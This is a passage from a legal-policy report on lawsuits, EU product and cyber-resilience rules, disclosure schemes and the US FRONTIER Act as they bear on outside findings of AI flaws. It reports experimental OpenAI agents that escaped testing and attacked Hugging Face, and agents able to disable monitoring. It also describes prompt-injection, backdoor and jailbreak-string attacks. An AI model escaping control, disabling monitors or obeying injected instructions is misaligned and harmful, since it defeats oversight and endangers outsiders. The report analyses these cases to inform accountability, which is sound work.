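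Each letter put the companies on notice, so a company that received one would find it hard to say later that nobody had told it about the danger. However, neither letter could compel the companies to agree. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. The companies had to answer, although the order was part of a study rather than a prosecution.

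Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from outside the company as well as inside it, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance among the claims, and reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

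Eight more states sued on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states rely on whistleblowers and other insiders to show what the company should have known. The states also allege that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to bypass, which outside testers are well placed to demonstrate.

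OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wanted rules for the whole industry. The argument that no system could be perfect is a fair defence to a claim that OpenAI should have prevented every harmful answer, but a weaker one to a claim of deception, because OpenAI chose how to describe the product's safety.

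The 2025 letters may have helped to prepare these suits. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a large settlement with Meta in August 2026 also encouraged attorneys general to pursue technology companies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. The case concerns how OpenAI develops models, which a court could order the company to change if California wins.

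The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, including the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but did not provide them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI failed to set up the robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules.

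The other law concerns public nuisance, a condition that endangers or interferes with the community at large. Attorneys general traditionally used it against things like polluted rivers, and it is less clear whether it fits AI development. In 2017 a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend it to the marketing of opioids, partly because the court did not want nuisance law to replace product liability law. OpenAI could make a similar objection, and California could answer that the agents attacked outsiders who had never chosen to use the product.

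| Remedy California wants | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Injunction | A court order to change OpenAI's practices |
| Abatement | Removal of the continuing danger |
| Disgorgement | Giving up profits from the unlawful practices |
| Civil penalties | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |

The injunction and abatement matter most for outside findings because either could create a duty to correct. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, mentions only money penalties. The penalties in this case depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents over 80 times. If 80 of those incidents counted as one violation each, the two OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. California courts did this in a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, which ended in a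 penalty of about $302 million.

Some of the evidence in the case comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face, the company attacked, told OpenAI about the attack days after it began, and the state treats this delay as proof of poor monitoring. The complaint says that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went on to attack, the same figures that the evaluator METR had published in August. The complaint also says that both OpenAI and third parties have since identified similar attacks.

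But most of this evidence came too late to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the July attack. The state relies mainly on the company's own knowledge to show that, saying that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. METR's findings would count for more if OpenAI's agents attacked someone else after August, because by then the company had a detailed account of how such an attack could happen.

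OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its talks with the attorney general. The first argument could work against OpenAI, because a danger known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. The improvements are a better answer to the request for an injunction, because a court may see less need to order changes that a company has already made.

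The state disputes how open OpenAI has been. It says the company answered its subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. However, the state also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's discovery that internal agents could disable monitoring. The suit may therefore discourage other developers from publishing such discoveries. A court could reduce this effect by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favor when it sets penalties.

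In November, four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private claimants under this California law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this condition if it diverts resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the spending is not just for the lawsuit. A group that spent money protecting people from a fault it had found might therefore be able to sue, though most individual testers cannot.

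### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they took care. The rules date from 1985, and the EU updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new version applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers software whether people use it online or download it, but exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

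The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to adopt by the same date. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany's law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. An injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

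A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. An outsider's earlier report can help prove the defect. It also weakens the defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, because someone had already found it.

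The rules on updates may be the most important change for AI products. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, while the product is still within their control.

Suppose a German parent buys an AI medicine app in January 2027. In March, a pharmacist tells the developer that a recent change to the app's model makes it recommend giving children twice the safe dose of a common drug. The developer could correct this overnight but does nothing, and in May the app's advice puts a child in hospital. The developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the app worked properly in January. The AI Act may also have required the developer to correct the app, if the app counted as high-risk.

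The directive makes the developer pay compensation if a missing update leads to harm, but it does not itself require anyone to supply updates. The pharmacist has no right to a reply, and the developer would have owed nothing under the directive if no child had fallen ill.

The child's family might not know about the pharmacist's email. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the app was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. This makes it riskier for a developer to ignore a warning.

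The directive limits the kinds of harm for which people can claim.

| Covered | Not covered on its own |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Lost money without other damage |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination |
| Damage to private property | Breach of privacy |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Damage to property used only for work |

Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Other national laws may still cover those losses. The directive also does not provide for punitive damages, so a developer that ignored warnings owes the same compensation under it as one that received none.

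### The three sample findings

The voters in sample A may have suffered no damage that a court would compensate. Someone who misses a registration deadline loses a vote, which has no market price, and may never discover why. The EU directive does not list a lost vote as damage. It also does not treat information in itself as a product, so a developer could argue that the directive does not cover a wrong date.

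Consumer protection law offers a better route if the company made a definite promise. OpenAI had announced that it would display reliable information on registration and voting. If ChatGPT often failed to do so, an attorney general could use the study as evidence that the announcement misled people, without having to find a voter who had lost anything. The researchers should therefore keep a copy of the announcement along with the wrong answers. A company that had promised nothing about elections would be harder to pursue, and any company could respond by withdrawing its promise.

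Sample B may not lead to compensation either. The academic's percentages do not show that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool, since an employer might have rejected her later anyway. Under the EU directive, discrimination alone is not enough for a claim, so applicants would have to claim under equality law.

The finding matters more under US discrimination law. A common rule of thumb treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and the ratio here is two-thirds. The employer is the usual defendant, but in 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's case against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as employers' agent. If rejected women brought a similar case, the academic's email could help show when the developer learned of the disparity. The developer would then have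 to explain why it had kept selling the same tool.

In sample C, nobody has been hurt, so nobody can yet claim damages for injury. If someone later used the model to make a biological weapon, the testers' evidence and its date could be decisive in a US negligence case. The developer would probably argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, but that argument is less convincing when testers had warned it about exactly that crime. Under the EU directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victims, although the victims would still have to prove that the model was defective and contributed to the attack.

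An attorney general might be able to sue before an attack happens. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI concerns future danger as well as past incidents, and a court that accepted it might also accept a claim over a model that helps people make weapons. The testers could send the state their evidence in confidence but could not force it to sue.

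## Duties to fix reported software flaws, and proposals to extend them to AI

Liability law can make a company pay for ignoring a warning, while software-security law requires the company to fix the flaw. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will soon require companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to accept reports of security flaws, examine them and repair the faults. The act covers some attacks on AI models but not biased or false answers. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for such answers, and a bill in the US Congress would require the largest developers to respond to some findings about catastrophic risks.

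### What manufacturers must do

The Act mainly binds manufacturers, the companies that sell a product under their own name. Their duties come from Articles 13 and 14 and from Annex I, which lists the technical requirements.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Receive | Publish a contact address for reports of vulnerabilities, and give users a contact point that is not purely automated |
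| Assess | Have procedures for processing reports from outsiders, record relevant information they provide, and update its risk assessment where applicable |
| Report | Tell the authorities if attackers are already using a vulnerability, or if a severe security incident occurs |
| Explain | Publish details of a vulnerability after fixing it |
| Correct | Remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", normally with a free security update |

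Article 13(8) of the Cyber Resilience Act expressly covers vulnerabilities reported from "internal or external sources", so a company cannot ignore a report just because it came from outside the company. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an academic has to argue that an email gave the developer "reason to consider" its system faulty.

The manufacturer must also adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under this long-standing practice, the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes the finding. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The Act leaves such time limits to the company's policy and does not entitle the finder to a reply.

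Someone who reports a software flaw and gets no response can turn to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, these teams act as intermediaries. They accept anonymous reports, contact the company and help negotiate a publication date. Someone who finds bias in an AI hiring tool has no comparable official intermediary.

The duty to correct depends on the risk, so a company may fix a dangerous flaw before a trivial one. The duty lasts for the product's support period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If the flaw is in a component that another company made, the manufacturer must tell that company and protect its own customers. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

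### The deadlines and the two starting dates

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report to their CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform.

| Report | Vulnerability that attackers are using | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
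| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The deadlines in the middle column apply only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw on their own computer does not trigger them, but an outsider who discovers an attack and sends the manufacturer proof of it probably does.

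The duties to accept reports and fix flaws apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties cover products already on the market. The duties to fix generally do not cover products that went on sale before that date, unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. The AI Act has a similar exemption for older hiring tools.

### One flaw, from report to repair

Suppose that in January 2028 a German company starts selling a phone app that reads and answers email using an AI model on the company's own servers. On 6 March, a researcher shows the company that hidden text in an incoming email can make the app forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger.

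| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The researcher's report arrives | Examine it and remedy the flaw without delay |
| 20 March, 10 a.m. | The company's logs show criminals using the flaw | Tell affected users, and what they can do to protect themselves |
| 21 March, 10 a.m. | | Send the early warning by this time |
| 23 March, 10 a.m. | | Send the fuller notification by this time |
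| 27 March | The company releases an update | Offer it free and publish details of the flaw |
| 10 April | | Send the final report by this date |

Between 6 and 20 March the company did not have to report anything to the authorities, because nobody had yet exploited the flaw. Whether it acted "without delay" is debatable, since the Act sets no specific number of days. If the company could have switched off automatic forwarding on 7 March while it worked on a proper fix, three weeks looks too slow. The deadline for the final report is counted from the fix, so a company that takes longer to fix a flaw can also submit that report later, although the CSIRT can ask for updates in the meantime.

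If the researcher had written in December 2026 about a flaw in an app already on sale, the Act would not have required the company to fix it. The company would not have had to report anything until it knew of an attack.

### Which AI products count

The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers "remote data processing", which means processing on distant computers that the product needs for one of its functions, using software the manufacturer designed or had designed. A recital gives the example of a mobile app that depends on the manufacturer's own online service. A chatbot app fits that description well, so the servers that run its model should count too.

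The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover websites unless they support a product's functions. Cloud services that people use only through a website instead fall under NIS2, which requires companies to manage security risks but does not give their customers' testers the same detailed assurance that flaws will be fixed. The same flaw in the same model could therefore fall under the Act when someone uses the phone app, but outside it when a developer offers the model only in a browser, as with many hiring tools.

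A company that builds another developer's model into its app must deal with vulnerabilities in the model if it downloads the model and ships it with the product, because the model is then a component. If the app instead sends questions to a model that someone else designed and runs, the company can argue that the model is outside its responsibility. Free and open-source models are exempt unless someone supplies them commercially, for instance by charging for them or using them to sell other services.

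A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's requirements, and is shown to provide the necessary level of protection, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The recitals mention data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to cause model errors. Lawmakers evidently meant the Act to cover some faults in the model itself as well as in the software around it.

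### Why false answers are not vulnerabilities

The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", so a fault counts only if someone or something can exploit it.

| Finding | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an AI assistant send a user's files to a stranger | Yes |
| Planted training data makes a model obey an attacker's secret code word | Yes, if it endangers the product's data or functions |
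| A prompt makes a chatbot ignore its rules and write insults | Probably not |
| Sample A: a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline | No |
| Sample B: a hiring tool passes fewer women | No |
| Sample C: a model gives serious help towards a biological weapon | Probably not |

Companies already treat the first kind of finding as a security matter. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft gave the flaw an official vulnerability number and fixed it.

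The Act's requirements are about protecting data, functions and networks, and the model in sample C has leaked no data and suffered no damage, so a court would probably treat its dangerous answer as a matter for the AI Act. The testers can still argue that the Act applies, because EU law defines a cyber threat to include actions that could harm "other persons" as well as computer systems, and a terrorist who gets round a model's safeguards is exploiting a weakness to harm other people. Samples A and B involve no attacker, because the product harms people during ordinary use.

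### A disclosure scheme for AI behaviour

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and more than 30 co-authors from computer security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes a three-part system for faults that security law doesn't cover. It defines a "flaw" as behaviour that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so discrimination and dangerous advice can qualify.

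1. **A standard report.** The finder states which system and version they tested, how to reproduce the behaviour, which policy it breaks, how serious and common it is and whom it may affect. Finders also follow rules of engagement on how to test and disclose responsibly.
2. **A company programme with a broad scope.** Developers accept reports about all such flaws, not only security problems, and promise not to punish people who follow the rules.
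3. **A shared coordination centre.** It passes each report to every developer or other organisation the flaw may affect.

The third part matters because models often share weaknesses. In 2023, researchers led by Andy Zou at Carnegie Mellon University used freely available models to create strings of characters that defeated safeguards. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots from several companies. A finder who reported the strings to only one developer would have left the others exposed.

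For sample A, a good report would list the questions, the wrong answers, the correct deadlines, the dates of the tests and the error rate for each product. The centre would send it to every affected company. Anthropic could then check at once whether using its developer interface had distorted the results, instead of raising the point with a journalist.

The scheme would improve how companies receive and assess reports, the first two levels of duty, but would let them decide what to correct. It is a proposal for companies and policymakers and has no legal force, so developers can ignore it.

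### Legal protection for testers

People who test AI systems without permission can lose their accounts or be sued. Most products' terms of use forbid bypassing safeguards, and US laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks carry criminal penalties. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking law. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether "security research" covers testing for racial bias.

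In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was not to sue over good-faith research. The second, a technical safe harbour, was not to close researchers' accounts, and to give researchers a way to appeal closures. The second is more useful day to day because testers cannot continue without an account.

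US officials have been reluctant to write such protection into law. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against exempting research into bias and other harmful AI outputs from the rules on digital locks. It thought those rules were not the source of most of the researchers' difficulties, such as account suspensions. The private sector has moved a little further. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised.

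Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission, provided they do no more than necessary, report what they find promptly, and do not publish without the authorities' consent. The protection covers only security flaws. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models also restrains its signatories from retaliating against evaluators, but mainly those they have given access.

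A safe harbour protects the person who makes a finding but leaves the developer free to ignore it. Lawmakers who want developers to respond also need to create a duty to assess findings and answer them.

### Three objections to a binding duty

Bad reports could overwhelm developers. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said AI-written reports had wasted the team's time and that fewer than one in 20 submissions in 2025 had identified a real vulnerability. An AI company that had to respond to every report of a wrong answer would receive far more reports than curl did.

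This is a strong argument against a duty to answer everything, and a reason to copy the standard report. A law could let a developer reject any submission that lacks a reproducible example or, for a complaint about a pattern, a reasonable sample. It could also let the developer answer duplicate complaints with one published response. Curl relies on a small team, many of them volunteers, but the largest AI developers earn billions of dollars and can afford to pay people to read the reports that pass this filter.

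Flaws and fixes are also harder to define in an AI model than in ordinary software. After updating ordinary software, a programmer can rerun an attack to see whether it still works. A language model may give a wrong date one day and the right one the next, and training it to be more careful may make it refuse harmless questions.

Measurement can partly establish whether a fix has worked. Suppose testers ask 1,000 voting questions and find 100 wrong answers, or 10 per cent. After the developer changes the product, someone else tries 200 new questions of the same kind and finds four errors, or 2 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is very probably no higher than about 5 per cent, so the change has reduced errors but not eliminated them. The questions must be new because a developer could otherwise correct the original 100 answers without fixing the cause. The test should also count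 refusals.

Nobody can determine from statistics whether 2 per cent is good enough, or whether a hiring tool should pass men and women at equal rates. For such faults, a duty to explain is easier to defend than a duty to correct. The developer would have to state what it had measured, what it had changed and why it had stopped there.

The most serious worry is that disclosing AI flaws could spread dangerous details. Software companies can usually publish a flaw safely once customers have installed the update. But a prompt that extracts weapons advice from one model may work on others for years, and nobody can recall a model whose weights have been downloaded. Even a confidential database of such prompts would attract spies. Security experts raised the same concern about the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires companies to tell the authorities about vulnerabilities before a fix exists.

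But the danger comes from circulating the details, not from requiring the developer to read them. The testers in sample C could use a secure channel, and the coordination centre could warn other developers without passing on the full prompt. Testers also have less reason to publish to get a developer's attention when the developer has to reply.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

Congress has not proposed a duty of this kind for AI flaws in general. Its main bipartisan effort on frontier models, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), deals with catastrophic risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for comment that they had not yet introduced as a bill.

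The bipartisan AI draft would have required developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frontier AI frameworks, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that auditors would have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

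In return, the draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

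### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

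| Tier | Who is in it | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

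An outsider could confidentially report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. As in the states, the official would be allowed but not required to review reports from the public. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York and Illinois.

The definition of an incident is wider than California's. It would cover the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Under it, the developer would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which a California official said did not meet the state's threshold.

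The yearly compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, so the developer would not have to answer the auditor's recommendations.

The licensed verifiers are the bill's most important addition for outside testers. A verifier would judge whether a very large developer had adequate safeguards and had kept its promises. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrective actions. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or intended to do about them. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough.

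A verifier would also have to issue an extra report if "new information" showed that an earlier favourable assessment was no longer valid. Nothing restricts where the information comes from. If the testers in sample C convinced the verifier that the developer's own biology test had missed the danger, the bill would set these deadlines:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | The verifier decides that its earlier assessment no longer holds |
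| 8 March | It sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary by this date |
| 15 March | The developer describes its corrective actions by this date |
| 22 March | The verifier gives its opinion on them by this date |
| 29 March | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by this date |

This would be a much firmer duty to explain than any in the state laws, but the testers would have to persuade the verifier first. The bill neither obliges the verifier to read unsolicited evidence nor sets a deadline for the decision that starts the process. The verifier would still have a strong reason to take good evidence seriously. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

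The developer could still refuse to make the change. The bill requires the developer to describe its actions but not to achieve an acceptable result, so it might write that it intended to take no action. The public would not necessarily find out, because the developer must publish only the regular assessments, not the extra ones.

Refusal would be risky if the danger was immediate, because a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The order would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, and violating it could bring a penalty of $10 million a day. The Secretary could choose whether to act, so an outside finding could lead to a forced correction but wouldn't guarantee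 one.

Unlike California's frontier law, the bill would also expressly let courts order a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer had promised not to release a model like the one in sample C without a certain safeguard, the US attorney general could ask a judge to enforce that promise.

### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would override state law on a narrower range of subjects than the June draft, but with no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, independent audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. A developer might dispute whether a law already in force is "new", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

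The bill would give outsiders the verifiers but remove some of their protection against misleading claims. California and New York ban false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the bill's bans would cover only certain documents. It would penalise knowingly false statements in the report that accompanies a model, false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that a very large developer sends the Under Secretary after its regular assessments. A developer that received strong evidence of danger could keep calling its model safe in speeches and blog posts without violating the bill's bans.

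The bill would leave general laws in place, including the unfair-competition and nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI. States could also keep rules on how employers and others use AI, so the bill should not affect discrimination claims like those in sample B. But it would probably stop states from requiring developers to answer outsiders' warnings about biological weapons, because an answer would disclose how the developer manages a catastrophic risk.

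Some critics of the June draft welcomed the changes. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements. Others doubt that the government could run the system. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. The new bill provides neither, and it creates the Under Secretary's post in a definition. The Under Secretary would have to license the verifiers, write the rules and decide which of the public's reports to read.
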